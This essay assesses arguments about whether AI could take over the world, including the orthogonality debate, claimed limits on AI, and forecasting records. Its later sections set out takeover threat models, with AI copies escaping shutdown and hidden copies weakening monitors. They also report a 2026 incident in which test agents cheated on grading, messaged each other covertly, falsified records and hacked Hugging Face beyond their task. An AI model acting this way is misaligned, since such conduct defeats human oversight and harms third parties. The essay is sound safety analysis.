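Even if nobody ever models a brain exactly, machines might still match what brains do. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which means getting the same results by any method, from emulation, which means getting them in the same way. For example, two people can sort a pack of cards into the same order by different procedures. The book's argument requires emulation of the human brain, but many AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation.

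He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Likewise, Deep Blue's engineers didn't need to understand Kasparov's brain to build a computer that beat him at chess.

A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could say that chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, and that general intelligence may be different because it involves the whole brain. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and psychiatric illness can seriously impair thinking by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that every intelligent machine would need the same ones. An electric motor, for example, runs without the spark plugs that a petrol engine needs.

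A machine also doesn't have to be equivalent to one particular brain. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and Rapaport says AGI only has to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith demand extremely accurate models because they think inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that replaces people in natural surroundings. But people make inexact predictions all the time. A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without a mathematical proof that it will never crash.

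A model that leaves out some details may work better than one that includes them all. Rapaport, following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, argues that anything that tried to consider every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. Someone crossing a road needs to judge the speed of the cars but can ignore the positions of their molecules.

People can also produce intelligence without having a theory of it. Parents do so without being able to predict what their child will say. Developers of language models trained networks on text without writing down equations for conversation, and the networks gained abilities that nobody had programmed in directly. In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. By 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately,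 although he denied that it understood anything.

He wasn't enthusiastic about such models, and expected that AGI would also need other methods, such as explicit rules for reasoning and common sense. But he objected that Landgrebe and Smith treated the failings of one method as if they applied to all. He compared them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

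### Would a sound proof rule out a takeover?

If Lucas were right, every computer would have at least one truth that it could not prove but a person could see. That truth would be a peculiar statement about the computer's own rules. An AI could break into a bank or design a virus without needing to prove that statement. The argument would matter for takeover only if strategy or invention required the same insight, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think they do.

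The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about resembling people. Even if it were true of human behaviour, an AI could be very good at gaining power without behaving as a person would. Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves win without imitating human players. Similarly, an AI that controlled a power station would be dangerous even if psychologists could learn nothing from it. An AI would gain from seeming human in some situations, such as impersonating an official over a long period, but it would only have to fool the people it dealt with, which is much easier than matching human behaviour in general.

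Landgrebe and Smith's argument would offer more protection. If machines could never cope with new circumstances and people always could, an AI that tried to seize power would eventually fail in a situation it couldn't handle. Step 3 of the four-step argument needs this result. But the claim in their book's title also depends on step 4, which assumes that only a machine with human-level intelligence could rule the world. Rapaport remarks in passing that an AGI might do so even if it couldn't understand a pun.

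People, too, have taken power without an adequate model of the society they were taking over. The Bolsheviks could not predict how Russia would respond in 1917, and many of their expectations were wrong, but they held power for more than seventy years.

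## Have claimed limits on AI lasted?

Without a proof that machines will never solve unfamiliar problems, belief in step 3 has to rest on the experience that machines have always failed at certain things, so perhaps they always will. People already argued this way when few digital computers existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing listed things they said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new.

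Alan Turing noticed that people who said machines could never do certain things rarely gave reasons. He guessed that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each of which had one narrow purpose and was useless for anything slightly different. He compared them to English children, most of whom, he said, decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

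Turing thought many of these failings were engineering limits caused by a lack of memory, not limits in principle as other people believed. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits.

Turing's reply removes a bad reason for believing in a limit, but it doesn't show that no limit exists. A child who generalizes from the people they have met might wrongly conclude that everybody speaks English and rightly conclude that everybody has a heart. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He expected that after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly.

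Computers had that much memory by 2000 but couldn't hold such a conversation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had said in a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, that they were highly unlikely to do so. Chatbots fulfilled Turing's prediction about two decades late, and they needed new methods as well as more memory than he had expected.

### Originality

The best-known claim that machines can't do anything new dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

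Turing thought this fairly described the evidence she had. But her remark doesn't set a limit even for the machine she was writing about, because Babbage's design was universal. With enough speed and storage, it could have imitated any later digital computer, including one that learned.

A program that learns can do things its programmers don't know how to do. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved with practice and eventually beat a former Connecticut champion. In 2026, nobody at OpenAI could have told a machine, step by step, how to disprove Erdős's conjecture, because nobody there knew how.

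Some critics would credit a machine's original work to its teachers. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

He also predicted that critics would be unimpressed by success. When people are told how a machine could do one of these things, he wrote, they tend to find the method "rather base". Someone who argues like this has changed the claim from "no machine will do it" to "no machine will do it in a way I respect", which no result can refute.

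### Common sense

Dreyfus (1965) made a more careful case for a limit in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, and much of it turned out to be right. He was replying to some very confident researchers. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. By 1960 the chess program Simon had helped write was losing to a ten-year-old novice. Another researcher said a computer had found a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had already known it in about AD 300.

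Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success, grand promises and unexpected difficulty, which he explained with the example of a computer betting on a horse race. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results usually matter most, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, but one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the decisive one. A second program could choose which facts to check, but it would have the same difficulty choosing.

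Dreyfus thought people avoid this by keeping countless facts at the edge of their awareness and noticing the ones that matter. He concluded that ill-structured problems and the translation of ordinary language were "totally intractable" for digital computers, and that "the boundary is near".

He was right that progress would be slow and that nobody would produce common sense by writing down facts and rules. But digital computers now translate ordinary language well, and language models usually work out from context what an ambiguous sentence means. Programmers trained neural networks on enormous numbers of examples, and the networks learned which features of a situation tend to matter without anyone listing the relevant facts.

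Dreyfus had come close to describing this solution. He wrote that people usually learn such skills from examples and use them without consulting rules. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought these tasks might need a new type of computer whose separate parts did not do simple, easily described jobs. A neural network fits that description fairly well, except that it runs as a program on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus had found a real limit of programs made of explicit rules, but he mistook it for a limit of all digital computers.

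Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge him similarly in *AI prediction case study 2*. They call his paper astoundingly prescient for 1965, and say he went wrong mainly by pushing his predictions to extremes and not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods.

### Chess without general intelligence

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the opposite mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He accepted that a program might someday beat everyone at chess, but he thought such a program would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

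Deep Blue refuted this without showing any sign of general intelligence. It could only produce extraordinarily good moves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. (A bishop can't, because it only moves diagonally.)

This is the best historical argument for durable limits. When people say that a task requires intelligence, they usually mean that people need intelligence to do it. Engineers may then find a method that does only that task, which passes the test without bringing general ability any closer. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) makes the same complaint about Chollet's grid puzzles. The start-up Poetiq scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles of version 2 with a system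 that had a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct its mistakes. One observer objected that the system was specific to these puzzles and might be of little use elsewhere.

After Garry Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, Davis argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov could step back from the game, work out where the program was weak and exploit it. An improved Deep Blue beat him the next year. He could still think about the game from the outside, but this didn't make up for the machine's advantage in calculation.

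Success at a narrow task therefore shows that a machine can do that task, but it is weak evidence of general ability. It also doesn't show that general ability will stay out of reach. Today's chatbots can explain how a bishop moves and discuss poetry at length. Hofstadter had criticised earlier language models, but the forum post *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him in 2023 as saying that progress had been "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard". He still thought it a deep mistake to treat chatbots as reliable authorities about the world when their only access to it was through text.

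### Guessing at explanations

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson argued that AI lacked abduction, which means guessing what would explain an observation. For example, you find water on the kitchen floor and suspect the washing machine. Abduction differs from deduction, which applies rules, and induction, which generalises from many cases.

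Larson told Tech Monitor that machine learning relied on induction, and that induction would never be enough for general intelligence. The site gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at nine every morning and concludes that it always will be, but is killed on Christmas Eve. Larson's own example is Copernicus, who had to set aside centuries of astronomical records to conclude that the Earth goes round the Sun. More data would not have helped, because astronomers were fitting all of it to the wrong model.

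Part of Larson's claim now looks false. In the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, the best models perform abduction, although in a small and orderly world. They guess at rules that would explain what they see and revise them when a prediction fails. These models got their abilities from training on huge numbers of examples, so a system trained by what Larson calls induction can learn to do more than generalise.

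The larger part of the claimed limit is undecided. No AI system has yet, without being asked, rejected a framework that nearly every expert accepted and replaced it with a better one, as Copernicus did.

Larson also said that self-driving cars were meeting obstacles their AI couldn't overcome. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, had told the same site that useful self-driving cars had almost nothing to do with general intelligence, since cities could redesign their roads and governments could change the rules on liability. If Togelius is right, the taxis show that Larson was too pessimistic about cars, but not that he was wrong about abduction.

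### Can language models be extended to general intelligence?

The present dispute is about large language models. In January 2026, LeCun said that these models would never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, a way to predict what will happen next and what an action will cause (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said they succeed "because language is easy", while the physical world is hard. His evidence was that domestic robots and cars that could drive themselves anywhere did not yet exist.

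Hassabis thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". He listed gaps including learning from a few examples, continual learning (learning after training ends), long-term memory and planning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was far more confident and said that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year. In December 2026, when that year was almost over, AI companies still employed software developers.

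Chollet had proposed an explanation for this limit in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A model's parameters are fixed when training ends, so he compared it to a database that can only return or blend what it already contains. Soon after ChatGPT's release, for example, people asked it whether ten kilos of steel were heavier than one kilo of feathers. It answered that they weighed the same, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web. Developers corrected such errors one at a time, but Chollet argued that making models tens of thousands of times larger hadn't fixed the underlying weakness.

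Then developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and scores on Chollet's puzzles rose steeply. According to The Decoder, Chollet called this a surprising and important advance. He thought it supported his view, because making models larger had failed on its own, and the systems that succeeded adapted to each problem as they worked on it.

He was right that size alone wasn't enough. But the leading models learned the rules of the hidden games by keeping their discoveries in their notes and reasoning, even though a commercial model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A model can therefore adapt without changing its parameters, contrary to what his comparison with a database suggested. However, whatever it learns during use has to fit into a written record.

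These changes also make it harder to say what the dispute is about. LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only". The leading models also learn from pictures and from trial and error with rewards, and they work inside harnesses that provide memory and tools. If those additions make them a new kind of system, LeCun may be right about an older kind that the leading companies no longer rely on. If they are still language models, his prediction covers a design that keeps changing. Step 3 is about AI in general, so it requires a limit that applies to both kinds.

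LeCun also said he couldn't imagine building AI agents that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. Yet companies have built many agents on language models. Either those models can predict some consequences, or agents can work without predicting them. The first seems more likely, since GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that predicted the results of its moves in a maze. But a maze has far fewer and simpler rules than a kitchen, so this result doesn't settle LeCun's claim about the physical world.

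### How well forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

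The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

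He blames part of his error on expecting scores to rise by a fixed amount. If progress works by doubling, a score that can go from 2 to 4 per cent will go from 10 to 20 over a similar period, not from 10 to 12. He was also unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

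| What they predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. The scenario AI 2027 describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At the revised rate, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

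Other collections of forecasts show different results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, four of the five it could settle had failed, including a claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five is a tiny sample, and bold predictions with early dates are the most likely to fail. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an older survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and concludes that their predictions, taken together, were about right.

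### Why the past doesn't settle the question

Many claimed limits on AI have been overcome, but this doesn't show that the rest will be. A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. As a commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* observes, "never" is "only testable in one direction". So apart from claims supported by a proof, all the settled ones have turned out false, and this would be so even if most of the unsettled ones were true.

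Some claims that machines will never do something are true. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, for example, so no new chip or training method will change that. This doesn't support step 3, though, since nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either.

Enthusiasts have often been wrong about AI, but most of their failed predictions were about dates. Simon predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, and it arrived in 1997. Such errors are a good reason to distrust short deadlines, but a poor reason to think that something will never happen. If AI usually arrives later than enthusiasts say and goes further than sceptics allow, each side will be able to cite many of the other's failed predictions accurately.

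Forecasters also prefer tasks with a clear result, so that they can score their predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra checks ten predictions she made that January. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. But it hadn't organised a wedding for 100 guests, which involves finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping track of who is coming. She estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected.

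Cotra warns against reading too much into that figure. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. Planning a wedding is also more like gaining power than solving an olympiad problem is, because it depends on other people who have their own plans and can change their minds. The forecasters Todd studied were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output, even though they badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

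Skill at forecasting may not carry over from one subject to another either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the forecasters with the best records built them by predicting what AI systems could do, often by extending graphs, and did much worse at predicting politics and culture. Whether AI could take over depends on politics and culture as well as on what AI systems can do.

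### How to test a claimed limit

Dreyfus's claim was worth making even though part of it was wrong, because he said what computers couldn't do and why. Later readers can therefore see which part of his explanation failed. Anyone who claims a limit today should be able to say whether the limit is in engineering, design or principle, what mechanism maintains it, and what result would show that it no longer holds.

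The claim that "AI can't really think" fails this test because it includes no mechanism and no result that would disprove it. Roitblat's claim about insight problems did much better. He said that people have to supply the structure a model works within. That claim would fail if a model solved an insight problem with no known answer, and models did so in 2026.

The lack of continual learning is a good candidate for a limit that still holds. Training normally ends before a model starts work, so the model keeps only the experience that the software around it saves. It is like an employee who forgets each working day overnight but reads her notes every morning. She can look up a customer's address, but she may lose her skill at calming angry customers, because that skill is hard to write down.

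State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model. That result would count against this limit. To confirm that the agent had improved, testers should give the same new tasks, with the same instructions, to a copy without the month's experience. If the copy did as well, the tasks had become easier or the customers had learned to write better instructions.

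If better notes were enough for agents to pass, their lack of continual learning would have been an engineering limit. If agents passed only after researchers found a new kind of model that could keep changing its parameters without losing old skills, it would have been a design limit. If no agent passed in 2027, the limit would have lasted another year, which would be some evidence that it is hard to remove but not that it is permanent.

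## Does taking over require human-like general intelligence?

If AI systems never learn to gain lasting new skills while they work, that would protect people from a takeover only if taking over required that ability. Step 4 of the argument makes a similar but broader claim, that a takeover requires the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Several writers have listed what an AI would need to take over, and their lists are a good place to start checking this claim.

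### What the main accounts require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has the most demanding list of abilities. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field. As Holden Karnofsky summarises it in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, such a machine could do the research to build a better AI, hack software all over the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and design weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough never to try anything that people might detect and stop.

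Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for less. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model covers the effects of gaining power over people. The system could work out what would happen if somebody tried to turn it off about as well as a person could.

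AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith says that a dangerous system need not be AGI or outperform people in every field that matters for strategy. He also doesn't assume that it can keep learning after training. But he deliberately made his criteria easy to meet, and he warns that some systems with all three properties might not be much of a threat.

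Karnofsky argues that AIs could take over without being superintelligent if there were enough of them. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer could do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would need a base where nobody could shut them down. They might get one by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them, or by appearing to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes.

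Karnofsky's scenario still involves general intelligence, however, because he assumes that each copy is as adaptable as a person at a keyboard. That is most of what step 4 requires. If he is right, machines could win without being more intelligent than people, but he leaves open whether they could win if they were much less adaptable.

None of these writers sorts the requirements by whether they involve unfamiliar problems. The table is a rough attempt.

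| What an AI would need | Does it involve unfamiliar problems? |
|---|---|
| Better abilities than it started with | Yes, if they depend on new research |
| New weapons or other technology | Yes, unless existing ones are enough |
| A strategy against people who resist | Yes, whenever they change tactics |
| Access to other people's computers | Partly, since many have known weaknesses but well-defended ones may need a new method |
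| Human helpers | Partly, since bribery and flattery are old but people differ |
| Safety from detection and shutdown | Partly, and more so once people start looking |
| Money and computing power | Often not, since it could earn, steal or rent them in familiar ways |
| Many copies working together | Mostly not |

How much an AI would need to invent therefore depends on what it can already obtain. One that controlled an existing arsenal wouldn't have to design a weapon. Nothing in the table requires the full range of human abilities. An AI could seize power without being able to cook a meal or comfort a child, and uneven abilities might be enough if they included the ones a takeover requires.

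### Why it might need a great deal

The best reason to believe step 4 is that people would fight back. They would disconnect machines, change their passwords and try things that nobody had tried before, and each response could present the AI with a new problem. Carlsmith adds that an AI that outperforms the best individuals wouldn't necessarily outperform the best groups of people, who would have the best technology and AI systems of their own.

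An AI also couldn't rehearse a whole takeover. A chess program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, and its losses do no harm. An AI would have no copy of the world to practise on, and a failed attempt in the real one would put everyone on guard. It could practise parts of the job, for example by attacking copies of a piece of software or trying out arguments in ordinary conversations, but it couldn't practise facing every government at once.

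In a 2017 essay, Chollet made a more general case against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine could improve itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent than people. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that people are currently limited by their environment, not their brains, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation.

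There are good reasons to think this. Carlsmith notes that a single person without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) likewise distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Even a highly intelligent AI would have to wait for cells to grow in a laboratory, and if it wanted better chips, someone would have to build a factory costing billions of dollars.

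Francois Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over its surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this is how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517. The chimpanzee comparison supports Yudkowsky, because people and chimpanzees have different brains. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, and the difference lay in their tools and knowledge, which is Chollet's point.

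Chollet gives a good reason to doubt that a machine could quickly gain world power through intelligence alone. His argument is much weaker as a reason to rule out a takeover altogether, because an AI can use the resources of the same civilisation as everyone else. It can read the same papers, pay the same laboratories and run on chips that other people have made. If surroundings matter more than intelligence, an AI of moderate ability with access to a company's computers and bank accounts may be more dangerous than a far more intelligent one without them, which counts against step 4.

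### Making up for weak adaptability

An AI that is bad at new problems can still solve them by trying many times. Thousands of copies can try different approaches at once, and when one succeeds, it can send the method to all the others, whereas a person has to teach others what they learn.

Machines may also make more attempts before anyone reacts. Models can already write much faster than anyone can type. Carlsmith mentions that a computer chip can cycle about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, though a model's advantage in thinking speed is smaller than that because it needs an enormous number of operations to produce each word.

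The number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose an AI has to get past ten new obstacles in a row to take over, and each try at an obstacle has a 30 per cent chance of success.

| Tries allowed | Chance of passing one obstacle | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One at each obstacle | 30% | about 6 in a million |
| Twenty at each obstacle | 99.9% | about 99% |
| Unlimited, but each failure has a 5% chance of ending the whole attempt | 89.6% | about 33% |

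If the AI has a 0.3 chance of success on each try and gets one try at each of ten obstacles, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. With twenty tries at each obstacle, it gets stuck on one only if all twenty fail, which has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. It therefore passes each obstacle with a probability of about 0.9992, and all ten with a probability of 0.9992¹⁰, or about 0.99.

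In the last row, each try has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 3.5 per cent chance (5 per cent of 70) of ending the whole attempt. Otherwise the AI tries again. The chance that it succeeds at a step before a failure ends the attempt is 30 ÷ 33.5, or 89.6 per cent, so its chance of completing all ten steps is 0.896¹⁰, or about 33 per cent. Even a small danger from each failure adds up, because an AI that no failure could stop would fail about 23 times on average before finishing. The AI's chance of completing all ten steps would be 79 per cent if each failure had a 1 per cent chance of ending the attempt, and only 2 per cent if each had a 20 per cent chance.

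The AI is equally adaptable in every row. Its chances go from hopeless to almost certain because the number of tries and the consequences of failure change. But the calculation relies on some large assumptions.

One assumption is that the tries are independent. Copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake, as Pushkin and Abbé found with GPT-5.2 and Checker Jumping. In the extreme case, the AI's method always works on 30 per cent of obstacles and never works on the rest. Twenty tries are then no better than one, and the chance of passing all ten obstacles goes back to 6 in a million. Even if each obstacle had only a 10 per cent chance of being a kind the AI could never solve, its chance of passing all ten would be at most 35 per cent, however many tries it had.

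The example also assumes that the AI can tell whether an attempt has worked. A program trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether it has succeeded, but one trying to win a general's trust may never be sure. The chance of success is fixed at 30 per cent in the example, though in reality both the AI and its opponents might learn from its failures. Finally, a real takeover need not involve exactly ten obstacles with no way round any of them.

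An AI's lack of adaptability protects people most when mistakes set the AI back badly and every copy fails in the same way, and least when the AI can experiment in private and loses little by failing.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a takeover have been careless about what kind of intelligence it requires. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

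1. People may well build superintelligent AI one day, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

Therefore superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, a superintelligence has more of the general intelligence that people have. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. If the meanings differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

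If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both cases, Müller and Cannon say, an intelligent system could think about its goals and change them, as people do. Someone raised to care only about making paperclips might come to see that this was a silly way to spend a life. If a superintelligence could do the same, there would be no reason to believe that it could have just any goal.

Purely instrumental intelligence has the opposite problem. A program can play superhuman Go without endangering anyone, because it never considers anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to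 win the war. A machine that can widen its view like a general is no longer merely instrumental. They see no reason why it would conclude "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but never that some things are more important than Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider the idea that some things matter more than Go, but it will judge that idea by its existing goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it will judge that choice by how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI offering it a huge number of paperclips to change its goal.

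Häggström admits that this could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination a tall order and concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also rejects the idea that a superintelligence must have good goals, and thinks current AI research gives further reasons to doubt it.

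*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another argument against orthogonality. Intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic. This may well be true of animals, but it is not very reassuring, because the values that shape a tiger's intelligence serve the tiger's needs rather than ours.

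Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs more than skill at one game. An AI trying to take over would have to notice when its problem had changed. That is a large part of handling ill-structured problems, so they give step 4 some support. But they haven't shown that this ability brings morality with it. A good con artist understands promises, trust and guilt, and uses that understanding to defraud people. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps causing a catastrophe.

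### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents widened their view in this way. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and each agent had to break into a particular piece of software by a particular route and bring back data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings, mostly for 7 to 13 July.

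OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which was unrelated to the tasks OpenAI had given them.

The attack began as an attempt to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task in the test. But they assumed that the program marking the test would also check how they had got the answer. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the program, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the test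 didn't include it.

Nobody had organised the agents into a team. One that had started the message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task and more time. The newer agent became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR judges that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even with a very long time to work.

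This makes it harder to rely on the weaknesses of individual agents for safety. Each agent's run ended, but its discoveries stayed on the board for others to use. The board did for the agents, on a very small scale, what Chollet says civilisation does for people. It also shows that a group can be dangerous without a mastermind who plans everything from the start. Many agents with similar aims and a way to communicate may be enough.

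The agents' written reasoning also bears on Müller and Cannon's argument. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. This is some evidence against the idea that a system able to think about ethics will act on its conclusions. It doesn't refute Müller and Cannon, because a model can write that something is wrong without having much moral understanding.

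Even so, the incident was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR describes no attempt to gain lasting power over anyone. They didn't find a general way to fool the marking program during the week METR studied. They sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

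The agents' shared mistake about the marking program shows why the tries in the ten-obstacle calculation may not be independent. Adding more agents didn't correct the mistake, because the new ones read the same messages and believed them. The mistake was also hard to check, because an agent had to submit its answer and end its run to find out how the program would respond.

Some of the reasons for the limited damage are less comforting. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking the site. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that their attempts to falsify records of their actions were aimed at the marking program. So the attack is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden their actions from people if they had tried. METR's investigation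 also didn't cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much darker view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. She imagines agents that keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The agents come to control the company as it hands over more of its work to them, and by then governments and armies may depend on its products. In August 2026 she thought leading agents would probably be able to set up hidden copies like these within six months.

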